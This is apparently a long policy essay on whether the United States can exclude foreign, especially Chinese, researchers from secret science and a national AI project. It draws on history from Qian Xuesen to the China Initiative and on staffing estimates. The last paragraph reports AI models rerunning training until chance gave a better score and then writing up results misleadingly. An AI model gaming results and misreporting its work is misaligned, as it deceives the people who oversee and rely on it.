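Most of the émigrés on the Manhattan Project had fled the enemy. Hitler's victory would have been a disaster for Bethe or Szilard personally, so their loyalty in that war was not in doubt. A Chinese engineer at a frontier AI laboratory has usually come to study and stayed to work. She may like or dislike her government, and she may hope to go back. Fermi and Bethe are therefore better evidence of what foreign talent can do for a country than of what someone will do when the rival is her own home.

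Fleeing one dictatorship did not predict how a scientist felt about another. The Joint Committee suggested that Fuchs's and Pontecorvo's suffering under fascism had clouded their political judgement. The project's main leak went to the Soviet Union, then an ally, which some of the spies thought deserved the help. Groves's officers had to watch for Soviet agents, but much of their effort went into hiding the project from Germany and Japan. A laboratory worried about China today at least knows which country to watch.

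The government also owned the Manhattan Project. The Army could draft a machinist, post him to a fenced town in the desert and read his letters. Rotblat could resign, but there was no competing laboratory to hire him. Private AI companies have no comparable power over their staff, and their researchers change employers often, so a present-day national AI project would have to create conditions that Groves already had.

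Stolen bomb secrets also took longer to use than a stolen AI model would, since a thief with enough chips could run the model without years of preparation. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, but the Soviets did not test their copy until August 1949 because they first had to build an industry to make the plutonium.

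## What later exclusions did to American science and its rivals

In the summer of 1950, a few months after a British court sent Klaus Fuchs to prison, the American government revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Nobody has shown that Qian gave away an American secret. In 1955 he left for China, where he led the missile programme. Since then the United States has several times shut foreign scientists out of conferences, laboratories and universities, with different results for its secrets and for the people concerned.

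### The rocket scientist sent back to China

Qian, listed in American records as Hsue-shen Tsien, came to the United States in 1935, earned his doctorate at Caltech and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. At the end of the Second World War, the Army made him a temporary colonel and sent him to Germany, where he was among the first to question Wernher von Braun, who had led development of the V-2 missile.

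According to Day's *A dragon in winter*, Qian's trouble began when he asked to visit his elderly parents in China, which made an official uneasy. The FBI then obtained a list of people at a late-1930s gathering that it believed was a meeting of "Professional Unit 122 of the Pasadena Communist Party". Qian denied being a communist, and two weeks later he announced he was leaving the country for good.

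Customs officers in Los Angeles seized eight cases of Qian's papers. Their order cited the Neutrality Act, the Espionage Act and the Export Control Act of 1949, and described the contents as technical data, "both classified and unclassified". It did not mention communism, as Krige (2018) points out in *Representing the Life of an Outstanding Chinese Aeronautical Engineer*. Iris Chang, who wrote the standard biography of Qian, concluded that he was shipping his own unclassified library.

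For the next five years the government held a deportation order against Qian but forbade him to leave. Officials hoped that his knowledge would lose its value. He sailed in September 1955, after the United States agreed to let Chinese scientists go in exchange for Americans held in China. Premier Zhou Enlai later said of the negotiations, "We had won back Qian Xuesen. That alone made the talks worthwhile."

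Historians still argue about Qian's politics. JPL historian Erik Conway explains in Pasadena Now's *JPL Co-Founder and Rocketry Pioneer Frank Malina Finally Gets His Due* (2023) that the evidence against Qian consisted of party membership cards that Los Angeles police had copied, and that his lawyer largely discredited them. But Fraser MacDonald's book *Escape from Earth*, reviewed in The Space Review, places Qian in Unit 122. Conway thinks people will always be able to argue about the membership, but he sees no evidence that Qian shared anything he shouldn't have.

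Accounts also disagree about whether Qian had always meant to return to China. He said he had after his return, and a museum in Shanghai presents his American years as preparation for serving China. Chang found that he had decided in 1949 to become an American citizen, as Ning Wang (2011) notes in *The Making of an Intellectual Hero*. Chang's version is more believable, because Qian had good reason to tell the Communist Party what it wanted to hear. If she is right, he would probably have stayed in the United States had he kept his clearance.

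### How much China gained from him

Qian's years in detention may have protected some details of American projects, but China had little immediate use for them. It had no missile industry, so Qian had to begin by teaching students basic aeronautical engineering. In *China's space development history*, Erickson (2014) credits him with training the staff, choosing the technical direction of the first generation of missiles, and persuading Mao Zedong and Zhou to pay for them.

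In 1962 Qian urged his colleagues to adopt PERT, a method for scheduling big projects that the US Navy had used to build its Polaris missile. The Navy developed PERT in the late 1950s, after Qian had left the United States in 1955. His American training had made him good at recognising what was useful in other people's work, and detaining him, for however long, would not have changed that.

Qian's importance is easy to exaggerate. Zuoyue Wang (2010), in *Transnational Science during the Cold War*, writes that China decided to launch its missile programme largely because Qian had come back. But about a hundred other Western-trained specialists returned around the same time, according to Erickson, and China's first missile was a copy of a Soviet one. Erickson also finds that Qian played no decisive part in the nuclear weapons programme. Qian is enormously famous in China, but Ning Wang argues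 that the party honoured him in the 1990s mainly for his political loyalty and as an example to other intellectuals.

China tested its own medium-range missile in 1964, nine years after Qian's return. No one knows how much longer it would have taken without him. Day relays the observation that these missiles were aimed at the Soviet Union for decades, so Qian ended up helping the country that had expelled him. This is a fair point about the early missiles, but by 1981 China had deployed one that could reach the United States.

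### The students who went home

About 5,000 Chinese students and scholars were in the United States when the Communists took power in 1949. At first the State Department wanted as many as possible to return, hoping they would spread American influence. Hundreds went back. One of them, Deng Jiaxian, had not been excluded from anything when he left in 1950 with a new doctorate from Purdue University. He became a leading designer of China's nuclear weapons.

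The policy changed after China entered the Korean War. In September 1951 immigration officers in Honolulu stopped nine students from reboarding their ship to China, and many others soon received letters threatening a fine of $5,000 or up to five years in prison if they tried to leave. The government also made it easier for them to work, and most found jobs in universities or industry. Zuoyue Wang writes that some then decided to stay, while others campaigned for the right to go home.

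Estimates of how many returned vary. Inside Science's *From China, To The US, And Back* (2016) implies about 1,000, while *Migrating Minds* (Fu, Jiang and Lan, 2025) gives more than 1,800 for 1949 to 1958. The returnees' influence was out of proportion to their number. By 1956, 129 of them had joined the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where they held a quarter of the associate-professor-level posts. In 1999 China gave medals to 23 scientists for its nuclear, missile and satellite projects, and nine or ten of them, depending on the count, were returnees from these years.

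The usual explanation for why Chinese scientists left the United States is that patriotism drew them home and McCarthyism, the anti-communist campaign of the early 1950s, drove them out. Fu and colleagues tested a third explanation, that the Chinese Communist Party had recruited them. Underground party members had founded an association of Chinese scientific workers in the United States, which grew to more than 700 members and 32 branches before it dissolved itself in September 1950. It circulated news from China, letters from people who had already returned, and appeals to patriotic duty.

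The study covered 1,165 Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science or engineering between 1945 and 1958, of whom 345 returned. It compared graduates by how many association members lived near their university, controlling for other influences. Each extra member nearby raised a graduate's chance of returning in a given year by about 0.3 percentage points, from a base of roughly 8 percent. If every member added the same amount, an average branch of 28 members would have doubled that chance. Members in the graduate's own field had more than four times the effect of those in other fields.

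Fu and colleagues conclude that the association mattered more than McCarthyism did. But they measured McCarthyism by whether a congressional committee had investigated anyone at the graduate's university that year, which was true in only about 4 percent of cases. A student in Iowa could have been frightened by reading about Qian's arrest in the newspaper, even if nobody on campus was investigated. The study is good evidence that China's recruiters succeeded, but much weaker evidence that American hostility was unimportant.

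### Open meetings and the Corson report

By 1980 officials in Washington worried that Soviet scientists were learning too much from unclassified American research. That February the Commerce Department made the organisers of a small conference on computer memory withdraw invitations to scientists from the Soviet bloc. The State Department asked several universities to limit what visiting Soviet and Chinese scholars could see, and the University of California, Los Angeles restricted at least one course, on composite materials, to American citizens. In August 1982 the Pentagon objected to papers scheduled for an optical engineering meeting in San Diego, and within days their authors withdrew more than 100.

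The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to examine the problem. Its members included people with long experience of defence work, and intelligence agencies gave them classified briefings. The panel reported in September 1982 that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, mostly through spying, equipment purchases and transfers by way of other countries, and very little through universities or open scientific meetings. If that was right, excluding a few Soviet visitors from lectures protected almost nothing.

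The panel, whose report is the best-known defence of open science, preferred what it called security by accomplishment, which meant staying ahead by doing better research. It wanted nearly all university research to be either classified or completely open, but it accepted a narrow grey area for fast-moving technology with direct military uses that only the United States and equally careful allies possessed. In those cases the government could use a research contract to bar citizens of designated countries from taking part, as long as it did not try to keep them out of classrooms.

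President Reagan adopted the main recommendation in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive covers fundamental research, which the Commerce Department's export rules also exempt. If the government pays for such research and thinks national security requires control, it is supposed to classify the work. Otherwise it may not restrict how scientists conduct or report the research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

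No later president is known to have revoked the directive. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it remained policy, and the Pentagon did the same in 2010. But the directive makes an exception for statutes, so Congress can impose tighter restrictions. It did so in 2024, when it barred citizens of four countries from the nuclear weapons laboratories, where many of the foreigners did unclassified research. The directive also doesn't protect the staff of a frontier AI laboratory, because their unpublished methods fall outside the category it covers.

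The case for openness has also become harder to make where China is concerned. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, warned in March 2024 that China was steering basic research towards military needs and restricting what left the country, according to Physics Today's *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security* (2025). Corson's panel had assumed that an open system would advance faster than a closed one. That is less certain when researchers in the closed system can read everything the open one publishes and do first-rate research themselves.

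### Wen Ho Lee and the weapons laboratories

In May 1999 a House committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, published a report accusing China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced nuclear warheads. The report presented Qian as an early example of Chinese espionage and said the spying allegations against him "are presumed to be true". It also repeatedly said he had worked on the Titan intercontinental missile. Day points out that the Air Force authorised the Titan only in April 1955, nearly five years after Qian lost his clearance and months before he left the country.

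Chang protested that the committee had misused her book, and scholars at Stanford University published a long list of the committee's other errors. But the underlying worry was reasonable. American intelligence agencies separately concluded that China had obtained classified information about nuclear weapons through espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons programme.

Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a physicist at Los Alamos and an American citizen born in Taiwan. The Energy Department dismissed him in March 1999. That December prosecutors charged him with 59 offences, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. They never charged him with giving anything to China. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information, and the government dropped the other 58. Judge James Parker apologised to him for how the government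 had treated him.

Lee had seriously broken the rules by copying weapons codes to an unsecured computer and to portable tapes, some of which investigators never found. But no citizenship rule would have applied to him, and looking for a suspect with Chinese connections did not identify whoever had leaked the warhead design. A system that flagged large transfers of classified files by anyone would have caught the copying years earlier.

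Congress responded by restricting visits to the weapons laboratories from countries it considered sensitive and requiring more background checks. Asian American academic groups called on scientists to boycott the laboratories. In July 2000 the *New York Times* reported that many scientists of Asian descent were avoiding jobs there, particularly at Los Alamos. How much of this was due to the Lee case is unclear, because technology companies were also hiring and paid far more. A physicist who turned down Los Alamos in 2000 could easily find work in California, so the laboratories' loss may not have hurt the country or helped China much.

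### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. It did not exclude anyone by nationality, but many scientists of Chinese descent took it as a sign that they were unwelcome.

The department never published a full list of cases or said what made a case part of the initiative. In December 2021, *MIT Technology Review* built a database from court records and official announcements and found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which also covers trade secret theft that involves no foreign government. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, but this rate is a poor measure of the quality of the evidence, because some cases were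 still in progress and many accused hackers were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

Some cases were serious. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet engine technology from GE Aviation. American agents lured him to Belgium, and a US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2022. No rule about laboratory staff would have stopped him, because he was a professional spy working from abroad.

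Prosecutors did much worse with university researchers, whom they mostly accused of hiding Chinese jobs or grants. They dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee, and an appeals court threw out the last conviction of Feng Tao of the University of Kansas. The best-known conviction was that of Charles Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard, for making false statements about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme and for tax offences involving his income from it. In 2025 Lieber took a full-time post in Shenzhen, China.

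Incomplete disclosure is weak evidence of espionage because it is so common. Michael Shannon, a former government investigator, told Physics Today that he estimated 75 to 80 percent of federally funded researchers had failed to report some foreign connection, and that only 3 to 5 percent of the omissions were deliberate. Shannon works for a company that sells security assessments to universities, so if anything he has a reason to exaggerate the problem.

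The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no racial bias in the prosecutions, but that grouping them under China's name had created a harmful impression of bias. He did not say how many thefts the campaign had prevented. That number would be hard to know, since no database would include a researcher who turned down a Chinese offer because of the prosecutions.

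### Counting departures and measuring fear

The best-known study of what followed, published by the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023, includes a survey by the Asian American Scholar Forum. In the survey, 61 percent of respondents had thought about leaving the United States, 72 percent did not feel safe there as academic researchers, and 45 percent of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them.

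Xie and colleagues also counted actual departures. They searched a database of scientific papers for scientists who began their careers at American institutions and later gave an address abroad, inferring Chinese descent from their names. They found almost 20,000 departures between 2010 and 2021. The annual number rose by about 75 percent after 2018, and the share going to mainland China or Hong Kong grew from 48 percent in 2010 to 67 percent in 2021.

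These figures show that more scientists left and that most of them went to China, but not that the China Initiative made them go. They are based on the addresses on papers, which don't record whether an author left because of fear, homesickness, or a good offer. Departures were already growing before 2018, and Chinese universities had been raising salaries and building better laboratories for years. The pandemic, which began in 2020, closed borders and laboratories, and violence against Asian Americans increased.

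A 2024 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues gives stronger evidence of cause. The economists used researchers' CVs to compare ethnically Chinese students with other students before and after relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, the Chinese students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. The period ends before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't explain these declines. But the comparison captures everything that changed for Chinese students in those years, including the trade war, visa delays and better opportunities at home, so it can't isolate the effect of the prosecutions.

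Flynn, Glennon and colleagues found that these students became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries instead. This matters for the argument about AI because a student who chooses Toronto over Stanford is a loss to the United States but has not joined a laboratory in Beijing. Most of the established scientists in Xie's data, however, went to China. The difference may be that a professor with twenty years' experience can ask a Chinese university for a whole laboratory, while a student is still choosing where to begin.

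Neither study looks at staff in commercial AI laboratories. A professor who stops applying for federal grants may lose most of her research budget, but an engineer at OpenAI doesn't depend on those grants. The engineer also earns far more than a professor and so has more to give up by leaving. For these reasons, the 61 and 75 percent figures cannot safely be applied to AI company staff. Most Chinese scientists who train in the United States have stayed. Fu and colleagues put the recent rate of return among those with American doctorates at about 10 to 15 percent, about half the rate in their early Cold War sample.

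### Visas refused because of a university

On 29 May 2020 President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which stops certain Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on student or exchange visas. It applies to those who have studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", the policy of using civilian research for military purposes. Undergraduates and permanent residents are exempt. President Biden left the proclamation in force.

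The rule is narrower than a ban on all Chinese citizens because it depends on a person's past affiliations as well as nationality. But it doesn't take into account what the person actually did. Somebody who studied civil engineering at a university with a large defence laboratory may fall under it just as somebody who designed missiles there would. The State Department has not published a list of the organisations it counts. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the rule could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the about 19,000 Chinese students who started graduate programmes in science and technology each year.

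By September 2020 the government had also revoked more than 1,000 visas. It has not said whether any of the holders had taken anything, and nobody has systematically tracked the people it turned away. Some presumably stayed in China, at the universities whose military work prompted the rule. Of all the exclusions since the war, this one affects the most potential AI researchers, and it is among the least studied.

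### Removals in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 about 60 foreign scientists, most of them Chinese, lost access to the campus of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Congress had just passed its ban for the weapons laboratories, due to take effect that April. Physics Today interviewed one of the scientists, a physicist, and reported that they had kept their jobs but now worked in a building off the site. The physicist could still run simulations and analyse data, but some colleagues had lost access to the equipment they needed for their experiments.

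The physicist felt isolated and hoped to find another job in the United States. This is one person's account, given anonymously for fear of retaliation. The three weapons laboratories would not tell the magazine how many people the ban affected or what it had done to their research.

These scientists had worked on unclassified projects under strict rules. The physicist could use only certain computers and did not have administrator rights on their own. Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, called the ban "a move in the wrong direction" and said that such laboratories already "know how to do security". The law allows waivers, but he said that in practice the government never grants them. His confidence in the laboratories' security deserves some scepticism, because Lee made many of his copies at Los Alamos while Hecker was director, although the scandal broke later.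 Hecker is more convincing when he says that it will take years to learn how much the ban has hurt American science.

NASA restricted Chinese nationals' access without a new law. From 5 September 2025, it barred those with American visas from its computer systems and meetings, according to anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg. When AIP's FYI, a science policy news service, asked how many people this affected, a NASA spokesperson did not give a number but confirmed that the agency had restricted Chinese nationals' "physical and cybersecurity access" to its facilities, materials and network. The restriction covered students and contractors involved in research, who could still work on NASA programmes under the older limits on dealings with China.

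The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department, planned limits that extended beyond Chinese citizens. Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), a local news site near one of its campuses, reported in February that the agency was preparing new restrictions on foreign researchers. Its sources inside NIST said they had received nothing in writing, and suspected that managers wanted to keep the policy unwritten because that made it harder to oppose. Five days after the article appeared, NIST said it was developing new criteria for its foreign associates and had not finalized them.

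The centre that tests AI models for the government is part of NIST, so a rule there could eventually affect who evaluates frontier models. So far, the reports from the three agencies show that people lost access or expected to, but not that any of these scientists had endangered a secret or that any have since gone to work in China.

### China's offers, and its own locked doors

China was trying to bring its scientists back long before the United States began trying to remove them. In 2008 it started the Thousand Talents Program, which offered researchers abroad high salaries, laboratories and housing, and it later added a branch for younger scientists. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang compared scientists who accepted that branch's offers with those who turned them down or stayed abroad. The recruits were very good, but the strongest candidates tended to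 refuse. Those who returned then published more papers as heads of their own teams than similar scientists who had stayed overseas, largely because China gave them more money and staff.

Scientists who feel unwelcome in the United States now have a more attractive alternative in China than they did when Qian left. China's appeal also means that some would return however well the United States treated them. China stopped advertising its recruitment programme once the name had become a liability in America, and recruited through less conspicuous schemes. Lohn's example of Chinese coercion is Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make Chinese citizens abroad return. Beijing describes its targets as fugitives from corruption charges, while the FBI says they include political opponents.

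More recently, China has begun to stop AI researchers from leaving. In March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with R1, a cheap and capable model, reports emerged that some of its staff had been required to hand in their passports. Around the same time, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials were warning leading AI entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States. The officials feared that they might reveal technical secrets, that American companies might acquire valuable technology, or that the United States might detain executives for leverage in negotiations.

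In 2026 the practice spread to researchers at other private companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Employers ask senior staff for their passports, saying their work may expose them to state or commercial secrets. They present the request as either company policy or government guidance, and no court reviews it. According to The Next Web, the authorities would probably find such a system hard to enforce if it grew from a few people at DeepSeek to several thousand across the industry.

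China's limits on its AI researchers' travel resemble American policy in 1951, when officials kept Chinese scientists in the United States because of what they knew. The Chinese government evidently believes that its AI researchers have valuable knowledge and that some of them might take it abroad. Both beliefs support the American argument for recruiting these researchers, though the travel limits also make them harder to recruit. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. American visa policy, better jobs in China and, lately, confiscated passports could all have contributed, and the figure doesn't separate their effects.

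The limits may also affect Chinese researchers who already work in America. An engineer in San Francisco who takes a job at DeepSeek might not be able to leave if she changes her mind. That risk is a reason to stay in the United States, if the US government lets her.

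## Could a national AI project be staffed by citizens alone?

How much the United States would lose by turning such engineers away depends on what it wants to build and whether enough Americans could build it. Several officials and writers have called for a national AI project, meaning AI development that the government runs, pays for or closely directs, but few have worked out who would staff it.

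### Genesis and the bolder plans

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing so far to a national AI project. The executive order that created it, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but its aims are narrower than that comparison suggests. It directs the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and scientific data on one platform, train models for fields such as biotechnology and nuclear fusion, and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The order does not aim to build the most capable general model or take over any company.

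The order has no citizenship rule either. The energy secretary must apply "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" to anyone who wants to use the platform, and outside partners must follow the rules on classification, privacy and export control. The president's science adviser is also supposed to look for opportunities for international collaboration. So the president chose vetting, in addition to the existing ban at the weapons laboratories. The senators who wrote to the energy secretary in January 2026 were asking for something stricter than the order.

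A year before Genesis, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed something much closer to the original Manhattan Project. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a programme for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI at least as good as people at every mental task. The details are about money and supplies. AI, cloud and data-centre companies would get multiyear contracts, and the defence secretary would give their orders the highest priority rating.

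The recommendation does not mention staff or nationality. It would fund existing companies, so their current employees, including foreign nationals, would presumably do the work unless the contracts required clearances. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* found no other reference to AGI or a Manhattan Project in the 800-page report and took the passage to be a late addition. If that is right, the commissioners probably never discussed who would be allowed to work on the project.

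Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who grew up in Germany, gave an early and influential account of a national AI project in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay he self-published in June 2024, according to Fortune (2025). According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he expected the state to absorb the frontier laboratories by 2027 or 2028 and wanted them to have security fit for the B-21 bomber. He imagined a few hundred strictly vetted researchers with security clearances moving to a secure site. Because only citizens can normally get a clearance, this would exclude many of the people at those laboratories unless the government changed the rule.

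In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose a national project, arguing that China would sabotage an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence. They picture a desert compound full of top researchers, "a large fraction of whom are necessarily Chinese nationals". They write that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many of the others would struggle to get a clearance. They predict that removing these people en masse would drive them abroad and make the United States less competitive.

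Hendrycks and colleagues cite no source for the percentage, and "double-digit" could mean 12 or 60. But they accept an uncomfortable conclusion of their own argument, that companies should not try to secure themselves against the most capable states. They would settle for protection against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Anyone who thinks China must not get the model weights will find that unacceptable, and will have to explain how the work would get done without the people the paper says it needs.

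*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a national AI project as a serious option but does not settle whether citizens alone could staff one. It leaves for further research whether more immigration could bring AI talent together in the United States. It also raises the question of whether light rules, such as requiring project employees to report foreign travel, might protect secrets.

### Who the statistics count

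The often-quoted figure of 70 percent, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the share of leading researchers based in the United States who were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It includes people a citizenship rule wouldn't affect, such as a naturalized American born in Seoul or someone from Ohio with an Oxford doctorate. Nearly all non-citizens were born abroad, so the share of non-citizens among these researchers can't be much above 70 percent, but it could be far below it.

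The Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, covered a different group, a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. It used the country of a researcher's first degree as a stand-in for their origin. Of those who worked at American institutions, about 31 percent had taken a first degree in the United States, 27 percent in China, and 11 percent each in India and Europe, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025).

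The country of a person's first degree can mislead about their citizenship in either direction. The data count a naturalised American who studied in Beijing as Chinese, and a Chinese student who came to Berkeley at 18 as American. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody has checked.

The 38 percent that Mahmood cited to Congress matches MacroPolo's result when it repeated the exercise with NeurIPS 2022. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes the figure as the share of top researchers at American organisations who had graduated from Chinese universities. Just Security instead gives 38 percent as the share of all authors at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading conferences who took a first degree in China. KrASIA's version is more plausible, because Sheehan and Zhuang report that people of Chinese origin already made up nearly half of all authors sampled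 in 2022.

In the same data, the share of sampled authors working at American institutions fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 42 percent in 2022, while the share at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent. Sheehan and Zhuang think more of China's best researchers now stay in China from the start. If so, American laboratories may come to depend less on Chinese staff even if nobody excludes them, because fewer will apply.

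The tracker covers conference authors, who are not a representative sample of frontier laboratory staff. Much of a frontier laboratory's research stays secret, and many of the engineers who keep its training runs going have never written a paper. The tracker also gives a professor of computer vision in Illinois the same weight as somebody who trains Claude.

Outsiders have only scattered evidence about who works at the laboratories. Katrina Mulligan's remark about half of OpenAI's research team makes half a fair guess at the non-citizen share there. The first 11 recruits Meta named to its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were all immigrants educated abroad, and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a *New York Times* report that appeared in The Star. That list gives birthplaces, and some of the 11 may well be American citizens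 by now. Meta had also hired them away from rivals at great expense, so the list shows who is at the top of the profession but is little guide to the wider engineering staff. There is even less evidence about the non-citizen share at laboratories other than OpenAI.

### A laboratory of 1,000

A government turning a private laboratory into a classified project would have to vet the laboratory's staff for security clearances. In the following example, the staff numbers are invented and the waiting times are assumptions.

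The laboratory has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 500 are citizens, 200 are permanent residents and 300 hold temporary visas. Fifty of the citizens already have suitable clearances from earlier jobs. A clearance takes eight months for a citizen with few foreign ties and 16 months for one with close family or long residence abroad, and one applicant in ten fails or gives up. The permanent residents have held green cards for an average of two years, so on average they must wait three more years to apply for citizenship, and the application takes another year. Their clearances then take 16 months. The visa holders must get green cards before they can begin the same process.

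| Group | Staff | Wait before classified work | Expected to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens with a clearance | 50 | None | 50 |
| Citizens with few foreign ties | 350 | 8 months | 315 |
| Citizens with close ties abroad | 100 | 16 months | 90 |
| Permanent residents | 200 | About 5 years 4 months | 180 |
| Temporary visa holders | 300 | At least 7 years 4 months | At most 270 |

Fifty people could start at once, and the total would reach 365 after a year and 455 after two. It would then stay at 455 for more than three years, until the first permanent residents could start. The estimate for visa holders assumes that they all get green cards immediately, but those born in India or China could wait many years longer.

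On the first day, 950 people can't start work, of whom 500 are foreign and 450 are Americans waiting for background investigations. The government can shorten the wait by hiring more investigators or by granting temporary access before an investigation is complete, although the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs began work on the British bomb that way. After a year, citizenship accounts for most of the shortage, since 500 of the 635 people still missing are foreign.

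Even with a lower foreign share, the project would be short of staff throughout its first year. If only 200 of the 1,000 were non-citizens, and the citizens were divided in the same proportions as before, 80 people could start at once. The total would stay at 80 for the first eight months, then reach 584 by the end of the first year and 728 by the end of the second.

These sums treat people as interchangeable, which they aren't. If the 500 foreigners include three of the four people who know why the last training run failed, 365 cleared colleagues may get less done than you would expect from their number. They could also get more done, because a laboratory that grew quickly may have plenty of staff it could lose with little effect on its work.

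The government would also have some choice about how much to classify. It could require a clearance for the model weights and the military work and leave the rest of the research open to vetted foreigners, much as Genesis allows. It could get a Limited Access Authorization for a particular British specialist, though not for most Chinese specialists. The more of the work it classifies, the more the figures in the table apply.

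### Taking the citizens from everywhere else

A national project could also recruit from more than one company. Three laboratories like the invented one would supply 1,365 cleared citizens within two years, more people than any one of them originally employed. A citizens-only project therefore looks feasible in terms of headcount, at least for a government willing to take American staff away from the private laboratories.

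Each of those laboratories would be left with its 500 non-citizens and the few citizens who had failed or refused. If the government let the laboratories continue, foreigners would make up a far larger share of commercial frontier researchers than they do today, and people outside the project would still know most of what the project knew when it began. If it closed the laboratories or barred foreigners from frontier work, about 1,500 experienced researchers would be looking for jobs at the same time. The prediction by Hendrycks and colleagues that exclusion would drive talent abroad fits the second case much better than the first.

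Sheehan and Zhuang have the best evidence on how readily such people leave. Of the 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American institutions in the original tracker's 2019 sample, 87 were still at American institutions six years later, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Those years included visa delays, the China Initiative and a pandemic. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* reports a similar older pattern, in which about nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American doctorates in AI stayed for at least five years.

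So suspicion and inconvenience alone do not seem to have driven most Chinese researchers out of American AI. The other studies of departures, which found a sharp rise after 2018, covered scientists in many fields. AI researchers are better paid than most of those scientists, and American laboratories have had the best chips. But the 87 stayed in a country that let them do the work. Only 41 of them were in companies, while 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or in temporary research posts. The study can't show what a senior engineer would do if the law barred her from every frontier laboratory.

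A few departures can matter a great deal. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two became leaders at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. Many American start-ups now build on its Kimi models. He left without a ban in place. To keep someone like him, the American government would need to pick him out in advance, which would have been difficult in 2019, when he was one of 675 names.

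### If AI does more of the research

By late 2026, AI agents wrote much of the code at frontier laboratories and helped with a growing number of experiments. A citizens-only project would be much easier to staff if agents could replace many of the foreign nationals it excludes. The evidence that they can is stronger for some kinds of research than for others.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. The study gave 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile users. Each participant described an experiment in words, a separate AI coder carried it out, and the participant read the results and decided what to try next. Each participant had 40 hours of computing on a single high-end chip.

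The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with that computing time as the best expert on each task, though the 95 percent range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The model's attempts cost an average of $282 each, and the experts' attempts $9,123. The leading models' efficiency has been doubling about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would grow sixteenfold in a year, but nobody knows whether the trend will continue.

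The problems were ready-made and had quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of two older models fell by half or more, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. None of the 540 submissions they classified had an invented component, but none of the human experts' submissions had one either, so the tasks did not distinguish the models from the human experts on this point.

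*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI models' ability to invent. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked for a new method of post-training, the later stage in which a model improves at particular tasks. It compared the results with a method that people had published too recently for either model to have seen. Fable's method did not help. Sol's achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after the researchers adjusted for how much it slowed training, and Sol seems to have got there by copying older techniques.

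Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote up the results misleadingly, so someone had to check all their work. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, which had apparently memorised the human method from their training data, came closer but still did not fully match it. This evidence covers only one method and a handful of models, but other results are similar. In the two case studies in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected the agents' work.

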